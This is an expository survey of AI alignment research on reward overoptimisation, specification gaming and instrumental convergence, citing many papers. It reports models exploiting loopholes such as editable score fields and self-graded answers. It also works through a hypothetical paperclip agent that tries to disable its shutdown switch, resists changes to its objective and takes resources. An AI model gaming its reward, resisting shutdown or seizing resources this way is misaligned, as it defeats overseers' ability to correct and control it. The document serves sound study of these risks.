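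This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) credits the familiar wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to a 1997 article by Marilyn Strathern about audits of British universities. Machine learning researchers use the narrower term overoptimisation for optimising a proxy until it does harm.

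### Two goods and one budget

Suppose the paperclip factory divides a budget of 10 between output, a, and safety, b, such as guards on the machines. The owner cares about both, and cares more about whichever is scarce, so the intended utility is ln a + ln b, where ln is the natural logarithm. But clips are easier to count than safety, so the owner tells the agent to maximise only ln a. The agent starts at a = 1 and gradually moves money from safety to output.

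| Output (a) | Safety margin (b) | Proxy | Intended utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 2.29 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 2.30 | −2.30 |

The proxy works well up to a = 5, and an owner who checked in that range would see both columns rise. After that, the loss in safety from each extra bit of output outweighs the gain. The last step in the table raises the proxy by 0.009 and lowers the intended utility by 2.29.

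The proxy cannot exceed ln 10, or about 2.30, but the intended utility has no lower bound, because ln b falls towards minus infinity as b approaches zero. If the agent must leave some of the budget for safety, the proxy has no maximum. For every division of the budget past the midpoint, there is another that scores slightly higher on the proxy and is worse for the owner.

Leaving something out of the objective doesn't always hurt. If the owner valued the two goods at a + b, moving money between them would make no difference. If the law required a safety margin of at least 1, the agent would have to stop at a = 9, and the owner would be no worse off than at the start.

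### Attributes left out of the proxy

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when such an omission is bound to do harm. Its model describes the world by a list of attributes, and a human prefers more of each. A constraint limits which combinations are possible, and raising any attribute brings the world closer to that limit. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value. The human gives a robot a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes. The robot gradually changes the world to bring the proxy as close to its supremum as it can, or to increase it forever if it has no upper bound. The model assumes nothing else about how the robot works.

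Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest value. This is because if a missing attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise one in the proxy, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

This might not matter, since the lowest value could be tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem covers when it does matter. Its condition is that, for any level of utility, the set of possible states at least that good is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, if you push the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or undesirable. They prove that this condition holds if and only if, for every incomplete proxy and any level of utility, however low, full optimisation pushes the human's utility below that level,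 provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The factory meets the condition if we measure each good by its logarithm. How bad the outcome can get then depends on how low the safety margin b can fall. If b can fall below about 0.10, the owner's utility ends up below 0, and if b can fall below 0.01, it ends up below −2.30. The owner who values the goods at a + b, and can go into debt in either, does not meet the condition, because any amount could move from one good to the other without changing the utility.

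The paper's example is a recommender system for online content with four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is their sum, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose a chronological feed starts with values of 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a utility of 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, utility can rise to 20, with every attribute at 5. But the proxy is highest when revenue and engagement are both about 7.07 and the other two are zero, which lowers utility to 14.1. Utility falls no further because pushing diversity below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them.

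The theorem describes the result of full optimisation, so it doesn't show when a real system would begin to do harm. It also requires an attribute that can become extremely bad, but it doesn't depend on the robot being malicious or using a particular algorithm.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is for the robot to leave every unmentioned attribute as it is. Suppose the factory starts with a = 5 and b = 3, leaving 2 units of the budget unspent. If the robot may not change b, it can only spend those 2 units on a, which raises a to 7 and the intended utility from 2.71 to 3.04. Any gain in the proxy now also raises the intended utility. However, the robot has to protect attributes nobody has listed, and they accept that this will be hard to do reliably.

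The other remedy is for the human to update the proxy at regular intervals. Updates alone guarantee nothing, because a robot could wreck an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain before the first one. If that is possible, switching the robot off immediately gives the best guarantee. The remedy therefore depends on the assumption that the robot wastes nothing, so it lowers an unmentioned attribute only as far as raising the others requires. The human can then choose the attributes that currently bring the most utility per unit of resources. With a = 2 and b = 8, for example, an extra unit of output is worth more than an extra unit of safety, so the owner can reward output until both reach 5, where the two are worth the same. This works if the robot changes the world slowly compared with the time between updates and does not interfere with them.

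Each remedy improves on the starting point under its assumptions, but neither is guaranteed to reach the best state. Combining them is guaranteed to reach it if each further increase in an attribute adds less utility and uses more resources than the last. In the combined method, each update gives the robot a proxy that includes the attributes worth most and least per unit of resources, and the robot holds all other attributes fixed. This method has the practical difficulties of both remedies.

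### Rare answers with enormous scores

A reward model trained on human comparisons scores the whole answer and gets some scores wrong, rather than leaving out a known list of attributes. Kwa and colleagues therefore treat the proxy reward as the intended utility plus an error. They ask whether the KL penalty, which grows as the trained model's probabilities move away from a reference model's, is enough to keep training from increasing the error instead of the utility. That depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

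A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Financial returns are a standard example. If a policy copies the reference model nearly all the time, but with probability 10/t gives an answer that scores above t, those answers add about 10 or more to the average reward. How far the policy diverges from the reference model depends on how often the reference model gives such answers. In the table, that probability is 1/t³ for the heavy tail and e⁻ᵗ for the light one.

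| Score exceeded (t) | How often | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, earning the same extra reward takes less KL divergence when it comes from rarer and more extreme answers. A policy could gain a thousand or a million in the same way as it gained 10. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward, a policy can have an average reward as high as you like and a KL divergence as close to zero as you like. If the intended utility is light-tailed, a policy that close to the reference model can hardly be more useful than the reference model. They call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", but the name overstates the harm, since the result is about as good as no optimisation at all.

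If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the intended utility, and that utility has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the intended utility without limit. Kwa and colleagues find the same division between light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors, under slightly stronger assumptions, when a system picks at random among answers that score above a threshold and the threshold keeps rising.

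Tests of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha, scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The reward distributions looked mostly light-tailed. A direct search for high-scoring sequences also failed to find a way to raise the average reward much with little KL divergence. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the Llama model was so unlikely to write it that using it 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it can't rule out a worse exploit.

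The theorem also proves only that bad policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely let both the reward and the divergence grow. The independence condition seems to be the bigger problem, because they believe real reward models violate it. Suppose a reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly but makes large, light-tailed errors on mediocre ones. The answers with the highest scores will then mostly be mediocre ones that the model overrates, and more selection will raise the score without reaching the very good answers.

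### Everything included, but wrongly

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) starts from a criticism of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that it attributes to a 2026 review by Neth. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a faulty proxy ignores at least one attribute completely. A designer could instead include every attribute in a formula simpler than the human's real values, and might hope that this avoids the problems described above.

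The trade-offs in that formula can still be wrong. Suppose the factory owner includes safety but gives it a hundredth of the weight of output, so the proxy is 100 ln a + ln b. This proxy does have a maximum, at a = 9.90 and b = 0.099, where the intended utility is −0.02. The agent stops there on its own, at almost the same point as in row four of the table above.

Cross and colleagues prove a general version for worlds where the attributes have upper and lower limits. The frontier is the set of states where no attribute can rise without another falling. Given enough optimisation, for any state on the frontier, some proxy that values every attribute will lead to a state at least as bad for humans, but no such proxy will lead to a state worse than every state on the frontier. In their example, an agent that runs a restaurant values both the number of meals and the customers' satisfaction, but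 it may still serve as many meals as possible and let satisfaction fall to nothing.

They also consider tests that compare the agent's values with human values directly. In one example, an agent controls two railway switches with four possible settings, one of which makes two trains collide. An agent that agrees with humans about the other three but gives the crash the highest score would choose the crash. With 20 switches there are about a million settings, and an agent could agree with humans about 99.9999% of them and still give the highest score to a disastrous one. If the world varies continuously, no test of this kind is strict enough, because someone can always take the human value function and add a spike at the worst possible state that is so narrow the test almost never lands on it.

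Nobody would build that spike on purpose, though, and Cross and colleagues say it is not a particularly natural function. They point out that not all proxies are catastrophic, and they expect the most natural ones to be well aligned if the test is strict. Their theorems prove that catastrophic proxies exist but do not show how likely training is to produce one. Estimating that likelihood would require knowing which value functions training tends to produce, and nobody has a good account of this yet.

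*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an error that ordinary training methods could plausibly produce. A person may choose vegetables over ice cream because they taste better or because they are healthier. If the reason was health but an assistant assumes it was taste, the assistant will keep cooking vegetables for someone who dislikes them, when it could have looked for a healthier ice cream.

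Their main example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability. When it succeeds, the agent reaches a stepping stone with a reward of −1. From there it can go on to a goal with a large reward, and then it returns to the common state. If the probability is 1% and the goal is worth 100, a round trip takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or 0.97 per step.

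Now suppose the proxy gives the stepping stone a reward of 5, because reaching it is a good sign. Round trips earn an average of 1.03 per step under this proxy, but staying on the stepping stone earns 5 per step. So the agent stays there forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible average.

Marklund and colleagues define a proxy as conflating means and ends if it blends the true reward of each state with the state's value, meaning the reward a person can expect to follow from it. For a three-state example, they prove that any fixed degree of blending, however slight, leads to the worst result if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to revisit. For more complicated environments, they only suggest two warning signs: the best states are hard to return to, and some unrewarding state that leads to them is easy to stay in.

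Learning from human comparisons can create the error. People who compare two short clips of behaviour tend to prefer the one that ends closer to success. The standard method assumes they are judging only the rewards within the clip, so it treats being close to success as a reward in itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps in this way, and the comparisons link all the states, the learned reward is the value of each state plus a constant. They also cite a 2018 experiment in which Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge with a learned reward. The agent had to climb a ladder to get a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

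### Measuring overoptimisation

The best-known measurements of overoptimisation in language models come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The researchers needed to know the real quality of a very large number of answers. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they used most of these to train smaller proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

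They then optimised a language model against each proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Under both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

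The constants α and β depend on the proxy model. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for instance, the best-of-n score would peak at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 samples per answer, and return to its starting value at d = 5.

Larger proxy models and more data gave better results, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance. Larger language models did not overoptimise noticeably faster than smaller ones. Adding a KL penalty ended the process sooner but did not otherwise help, because the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved. Gao and colleagues warn that the KL penalty result may be sensitive to their training settings.

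The fall in the gold score is a little puzzling. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent noise, and both had the same normal distribution, half of every extra point of proxy score would be real improvement, so more optimisation should always help a bit. Gao and colleagues conclude that their proxies must have had some other kind of error. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors were not independent of the quality of the answers, so the policy found features that the proxy rewarded and the gold model scored poorly.

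The same pattern appears with more than one training method. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences used in place of the gold score. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows overoptimisation, but each round helps less than the last.

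### Loopholes in training

Reward models fail gradually. Other flawed objectives have a specific loophole, and a model may discover it during training and use it more and more. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tested this by training language models with reinforcement learning in four environments, each with a loophole of a different kind:

- The model could behave safely only in situations that looked like tests.
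- An automatic metric could be improved by copying text.
- The score itself was in a field that the model could edit.
- The model graded its own answers and could overstate how good they were.

The models often learned to exploit these flaws without being told to. In some cases their ordinary performance stayed the same or improved, so an engineer watching the usual metrics would not have noticed a problem. The exploits carried over to other tasks only in limited ways. But other models could learn an exploit by training on the outputs of a model that used it, and several exploits were harder to remove when learned through reinforcement learning than when learned from another model.

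The researchers put the loopholes there deliberately, so the results don't show how common such flaws are in commercial training. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes of surprising solutions, mostly from projects that were not looking for them. Some were real discoveries, such as AlphaGo's move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol, while others satisfied the written objective without doing what was intended. Because the anecdotes were selected, they can't show how often the problem occurs. They can show that it occurs in many areas of machine learning, which makes it hard to treat loopholes as a quirk of badly designed laboratory tests.

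### Finding the breaking point in advance

Pursuing a proxy can help up to some point and then do harm. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that, for general-purpose AI systems, nobody can know beforehand where that point is, so developers can't rely on stopping just before it.

A trained model never fully satisfies its objective, because it has a limited size, learns from limited data and stops before it reaches the optimum. The objective is also never exactly what the developers meant. Theorems by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka suggest that the effect of strong optimisation depends mostly on how common extreme values of the intended objective are compared with extreme errors in the written one. If extreme values of the intended objective are more common, optimisation keeps helping. If the errors have the heavier tail, optimisation may become useless or harmful,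 and in the worst case the intended objective falls without limit. To tell which case applies, developers would need to know the distribution of the errors. That requires a formula for the intended objective, and they use a proxy because they don't have one.

Maier and colleagues conclude that developers should limit optimisation in principle, without waiting for signs of trouble. Developers could stop training early enough to leave a safety margin, or restrict the model's size so that it cannot be optimised beyond a certain level. They consider this urgent because they expect capable systems past the breaking point to resist correction, partly by seeking resources, which the next section covers.

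Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems hold only for particular families of distributions. They also call the harmful case a "plausible default", which is a stronger claim than saying it can't be ruled out. Kwa and colleagues' limited measurements suggest light tails in the reward models they tested.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give a different argument for a limit. They consider an agent that knows its environment and maximises a fixed objective based only on outcomes. A humanoid robot with random settings would fall over, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot maximising a random objective would rearrange the world into something that humans would probably hate. Marklund and colleagues count a result as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between these two cases. They give conditions under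 which a sufficiently capable agent will reach such a result unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Under the same conditions, limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces something valuable. In their follow-up, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), they note that earlier theorems usually don't separate catastrophic results from merely disappointing ones. In their examples, a catastrophe is an agent undoing benefits that past human activity has secured.

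The strongest objection to Maier and colleagues is that people have predicted the effects of more optimisation with some success. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the gold score for up to 60,000.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, go further and calculate a suitable amount of optimisation from the amount of preference data. In their model, the intended rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL divergence that the policy may use, and p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The improvement over the starting policy is then at most

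σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

A policy's gain is limited by both its allowed divergence and the information in the comparisons. A policy that stays within a divergence of K can gain at most σ√(2K), regardless of how much information is available. M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant, so the policy can do no better than choose the best of those. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1%, the second limit is reached at K = 8.7, and the gain is at most 4.2 standard deviations. Ten times as much data would raise these figures to 11.0 and 4.7. Increasing K beyond the second limit brings no further benefit and risks overoptimisation.

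Aouad and colleagues tested the formula by updating Gao and colleagues' experiment. A reward model with 70 billion parameters served as the gold standard and supplied up to 300,000 comparisons, covering 1,000 prompts with 600 answers each. The proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results, and it still held when the researchers added noise to the comparisons or changed the optimisation method.

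This is good evidence that developers can set a sensible limit for one common source of error, too few comparisons, but it addresses only part of Maier and colleagues' argument. In both experiments, the comparisons came from the same model that defined a good answer, so the data were sometimes noisy but never left anything out. Human raters may consistently miss a subtle mistake or a security hole in a long program, and collecting ten times as many of their judgements would not reveal it.

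But the same uncertainty makes it difficult to apply the limit that Maier and colleagues want. Nobody can tell how large a safety margin has to be without knowing where the breaking point is, so a limit could stop useful training far too early or take effect after the damage is done. Developers can reduce the uncertainty by having people check the system's work during optimisation, much like the regular updates that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose. This works only if the people checking can see the harm and it is still small enough to reverse when they find it.

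## From an objective without a ceiling to the pursuit of resources

A recommender system can only do harm through the content it recommends. A more capable system could find a much wider range of ways to raise its score. If it scores plans by the number of paperclips they produce, almost any resource could help it make more, including resources that belong to people.

### The paperclip maximiser

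The standard illustration is the paperclip maximiser, which *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) traces to a 2003 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Suppose the factory agent has the count objective and can act well beyond the factory. Its owner needed 1,000 clips and will switch it off tonight. If the agent works normally, it will make 1,000 clips today. If it spends the day trying to disable the switch, it has a 1% chance of succeeding, in which case it would run for ten years and make 3,650,000 clips. The expected score is 1,000 for working and 36,500 for trying to disable the switch, so the agent tries to disable it. It would do the same at any chance of success better than 1 in 3,650.

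The agent would also resist an owner who tried to replace the count objective with the target objective. It would judge the change by its current objective, under which a factory that stops at 1,000 clips is a terrible result. More wire, money and computing power would raise the count too. Such an agent could act against people without disliking them. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, quotes Bostrom's reasons for expecting this: people might be threats, and they are certainly physical resources.

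Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that AI systems with harmless goals can still be harmful, because sufficiently advanced systems of almost any design will protect themselves, keep others from modifying their utility functions and acquire resources. Omohundro called these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom called the idea instrumental convergence. An instrumental goal is one an agent pursues because it helps with a further goal, and agents with very different final goals may converge on the same instrumental ones, such as money or survival.

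For a system with a known objective, the argument has five premises:

1. The system chooses actions by their expected score.
2. The score keeps rising throughout the range that the system can reach.
3. More resources, continued operation and an unchanged objective would help it to raise the score.
4. Nothing in the score counts the harm to other people.
5. The system is capable enough to find plans for getting these things and to carry them out.

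If all five premises hold, and the plans don't use more resources than they bring in, the system will keep taking resources and will resist anyone who tries to stop it. The second premise is what "no achievable maximum" means in practice. A best plan may exist, but it goes far beyond anything the owner wanted.

Some instrumental goals don't need that premise. A robot that has to fetch one cup of coffee can't do it if it's dead, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to point out, so it has some reason to stay in operation until the coffee arrives. (A later section covers whether a threshold objective escapes the argument.)

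### What happens when resources get cheaper

Diminishing returns might seem to solve the problem, since most agents get less out of their second million than their first. Suppose an agent gains ln(1 + x) from x units of resources and pays a cost of c for each unit. Its score rises at a rate of 1/(1 + x) as it takes more, so it stops when that rate has fallen to c, which happens at

x = 1/c − 1

| Cost per unit (c) | Units taken | Gain | Total cost |
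|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 6.91 | 0.999 |

The agent has the same objective in every row. A more capable agent can get the same resources with less time and fewer failures, which lowers c. Diminishing returns alone do not stop an agent from taking more if its costs keep falling. The agent takes 111 times as many units in the last row as in the first, though its total spending hardly changes. The last unit is worth only about 0.001 to the agent, but it may have been worth much more to whoever had it before.

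Good behaviour at one level of capability is therefore weak evidence about behaviour at the next. An owner who watched the agent stop at 9 units might conclude that it had modest goals, when it stopped only because more resources were too hard to get. Under the count objective, each extra clip adds as much value as the last. If every unit of resources makes one clip and getting it uses up less than one clip, the agent takes everything within reach.

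Gallow is sceptical that costs fall with intelligence. A cost is something an agent doesn't want, so assuming that costs are low means assuming something about the agent's desires, which the argument is supposed to leave open. This objection is fair when the desires are unknown, but an agent with the count objective measures every cost in clips. It loses a day's production for each day it spends negotiating for wire, and a better negotiator needs fewer days. Greater capability would not reduce a cost that came from an agent's dislike of lying, although it might help the agent find a plan that requires no lies.

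### Whether a trained system aims at its reward

The argument assumes that the system chooses actions by their expected score. A planner does this by design, but in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner challenges the assumption for systems trained by reinforcement learning.

Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that got the rubbish into the bin, such as recognising a wrapper and reaching for it. Later, the robot learns how the button works and could press it itself. Turner sees no reason to expect that it would, because the training strengthened computations about rubbish, not about the button. Here, training selects for putting rubbish in bins as strongly as it selects for high reward.

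Some theorems guarantee that certain learning algorithms find the policy with the most reward. Turner replies that these theorems assume an unrealistic amount of exploration. A person who learned that way would inevitably become addicted to drugs if they were rewarding enough, even if they were on the other side of the world. A robot that tried every possible action at least once would quickly destroy itself.

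Turner's essay concerns a common family of methods that adjust a policy directly, and it left open how the argument applies to language models. The argument is somewhat weaker for them because they are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning starts, so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about reward that are already there. Turner has since accepted this, but still doubts that models will come to pursue reward for its own sake.

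If Turner is right, a training objective with no achievable optimum doesn't imply that the trained model has an unlimited goal. DPO's loss has no minimum, for example, but this gives the trained model no reason to seek more computing power to raise the odds of preferred responses further.

Even if the objection holds, the robot might still have an open-ended aim that nobody wrote down, such as putting rubbish in bins, with no amount that counts as enough. Turner expects such a robot to avoid pressing its own button, because it would foresee that it might come to care about the button and stop tidying up. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, adds that the robot would probably seek power over the button so that no one else could change its values.

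People can also supply a goal after training. Tarsney describes agents built around a language model. A user states an objective in ordinary words, the model makes a plan, and software carries out the plan. The next section takes up the empirical question of whether such agents treat the objective as something to maximise.

### Deadlines, opposition and something to lose

Resources help an agent only if it has time to use them. In Gallow's example, an agent that wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no use for advanced technology or a hoard of materials, because getting them would delay the milk. Joe Carlsmith makes a similar point in a 2025 essay. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to break into other computers, even if the extra computing power would help. Carlsmith expects many useful tasks to be this short, but not all. Someone might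 ask an agent to help a company grow over the next five years, and the count objective sets no deadline.

Even a patient agent may have too much to lose. Carlsmith considers an employee who could try to steal $10 million by hacking her company's payment system, with a 50% chance of getting away with it. Her decision depends on how much she likes her job, how much she wants the money if she has to live on the run, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how bad it would be to get caught. An AI system deciding whether to break its owner's rules faces the same considerations, and Carlsmith admits that earlier arguments, including some of his own, often overlooked them.

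The factory agent attacked its switch because it had only one day's production to lose. Suppose the owner plans to run the factory for five years, but will scrap it at once if the agent tampers with the switch and fails. Obeying is now worth 1,825,000 clips. A successful attack still brings 3,650,000, so the agent will try only if its chance of success is better than even. An owner can therefore keep even a paperclip maximiser obedient for a while by giving it something to lose and making a successful attack difficult. But this works only while the agent's chance of success stays low, and a more capable agent would have a better chance.

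Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, challenge the premise about an unchanged objective. They argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to pursue any goal it has. This seems right about an agent whose goals simply change, but less convincing for a planner that is deciding whether to let someone change its objective. The planner still has the old objective when it compares the two options, and under the count objective, keeping that objective leads to more clips. Gallow, who is otherwise sceptical of instrumental convergence, also finds a bias towards preserving one's desires.

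### Agents with random goals

The discussion so far has assumed a known objective. Bostrom's broader claim is about agents whose goals nobody knows, and in making it he conflates two ideas that Gallow separates. Power would probably be useful to such an agent, but pursuing it may not be rational. Gallow could achieve many things as a billionaire, but isn't trying to become one because the money isn't worth the time and the risk of failure.

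To test the claim about pursuit, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent with desires drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks which choices those desires would make rational. In a single decision between two options, such as seizing a mine or leaving it alone, each option is equally likely to be the rational one. Any desires that favour seizing the mine can be reversed, so that every outcome that was better than average becomes worse than average by the same amount, and vice versa. The reversed desires favour leaving the mine alone, and they are just as likely as the originals.

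Gallow finds that the agent is biased towards leaving less to chance, preserving its desires and choosing options that give it more choices later. But Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or resources, and concludes that the three biases give at best weak support to the view that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default.

None of this helps the factory owner, whose agent has the count objective rather than random desires. Under that objective, a mine full of iron is plainly worth having. Gallow's result is a problem for people who want to predict a dangerous aim without knowing anything about the system. *The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by deriving an incentive without assuming random goals, but it concedes that an incentive of unknown size is not a prediction.

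### What the power-seeking theorem proves

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) had already proved a theorem about agents that keep their options open. They considered environments with a finite number of states, each with a reward, and asked which actions are optimal for most ways of assigning the rewards.

Suppose an agent can either let its owner switch it off or stay on and settle in one of two rooms. The final state is Off, Room 1 or Room 2, and the agent stays there forever, so only the reward of that state matters in the long run. Any three different rewards, such as 5, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the three states in six ways. Off gets the highest reward in two of them and a room gets it in the other four, so staying on is optimal in four of the six. With 1,000 rooms, Off would get the highest reward in only 1 of every 1,001 assignments.

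The theorem extends this kind of counting. If the futures available after one action include a relabelled copy of the futures available after another, then the first action is optimal for at least as many assignments of the rewards as the second. The theorem also requires that the agent can't reach those futures in some other way. In Pac-Man, one of the paper's examples, dying leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most reward functions look nothing like the real game's score.

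Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by the average reward that an agent could get if its goal were random:

power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [best return from s − reward at s]

Here, s is the agent's current state, γ is the discount factor, and the average is over possible reward functions. Subtracting the current reward leaves only what the agent can still influence. If rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, a switched-off agent has a power of 1/2, because it stays in one state and the reward there averages 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in either has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers.

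The proof requires the agent to follow an optimal policy, which trained systems rarely do in complicated settings, and to be able to observe the state of its environment. It also requires an environment symmetrical enough for one set of futures to contain a copy of another. "Most" means most rearrangements of the rewards, counted equally, but designers do not pick rewards at random from those rearrangements. Turner and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They expect the main conclusions to hold more widely, but they only conjecture that agents concerned with the distant future will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

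The theorem also holds for objectives with a ceiling. In a finite environment every reward function has a best policy, and for most reward functions that policy keeps the agent switched on. So a ceiling on the score wouldn't guarantee that an agent lets people switch it off.

### Thorstad's case against the catastrophic conclusion

Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) describes how power-seeking AI might lead to disaster by 2070. In this scenario, companies are able to build powerful AI agents and have strong incentives to do so. Aligned agents, whose goals people would endorse, are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use. Some misaligned agents seek power over people, and their power-seeking grows until humanity permanently loses control, which would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith put the probability at about 5%,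 then raised it to more than 10% in May 2022.

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that this conclusion needs a much stronger version of instrumental convergence than anyone has defended. Many agents would have to pursue so much power that success would permanently disempower humanity, and it isn't enough that they would find power useful or pursue some of it. For example, Thorstad would find money useful and is happy to receive a salary, but wouldn't rob a bank even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law.

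For the same reason, slight misalignment is not enough. A system that put a little too much weight on people drinking green tea would technically be misaligned. To be dangerous in the way the argument requires, a system would have to put far too little weight on human disempowerment, or so much weight on something else that achievable amounts of it outweighed everything else. Thorstad calls the second possibility "rapid swamping".

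Thorstad doubts that developers will deploy systems like that. The usual evidence comes from simple agents, such as one that learned to put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see the tomatoes it had failed to water. Another learned to collect keys and ignore the chests they opened. Modern language models are far better at interpreting what people mean. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if it were a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. It replied that it wouldn't, and gave sensible moral reasons.

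This is good evidence that the model understood the instruction better than a literal-minded maximiser would, but weaker evidence about what an agent would do in the middle of a long task with real tools. A system can also understand a moral reason without acting on it. Thorstad accepts this in an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), but replies that anyone who expects superintelligent systems to be so badly motivated has to justify that expectation.

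Thorstad's first objection to the theorem of Turner and colleagues is that avoiding shutdown isn't the same as disempowering humanity, since an agent could want to stay on to save whales. Power in the theorem's sense is also just a good position for achieving one's goals, whatever they are, so a selfless agent would want it too.

In the next objection, Thorstad replaces the single Off state with Dreamland, an enormous network of harmless states where the agent does nothing but count sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has 1,000 states and there are two rooms, the highest reward falls in Dreamland for 1,000 out of every 1,002 equally likely assignments. The theorem would then imply that most agents enter Dreamland. If that is right, designers have a very easy fix, but if it is wrong because a sensible agent would see little difference between counting sheep and being off, it is hard to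 see how counting states could support a conclusion about shutdown.

The deepest objection is that rearranging an agent's values does not show how the agent will behave. Suppose someone assigns a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her. Swapping the numbers would produce a robber, but that doesn't mean the person is honest only by luck. If we add blackmail and murder to the list, most rearrangements would produce a criminal, but the person is no more likely to commit a crime. Predicting behavior requires knowing which values a particular upbringing or training process is likely to produce, and the theorem does not model training.

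An older theorem, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, comes closer to the paperclip argument. As Thorstad explains in the 2024 paper, the theorem divides the universe into regions and gives an agent preferences about what happens in each. Roughly, the agent doesn't mind draining resources from a region it is indifferent to, and prefers to drain any region whose resources would bring more utility elsewhere. Thorstad thinks such results concern trade-offs between values more than instrumental convergence. That is probably true, but the paperclip maximiser makes the same kind of trade-off, since its objective gives no weight to the region where people live.

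### When power is within easy reach

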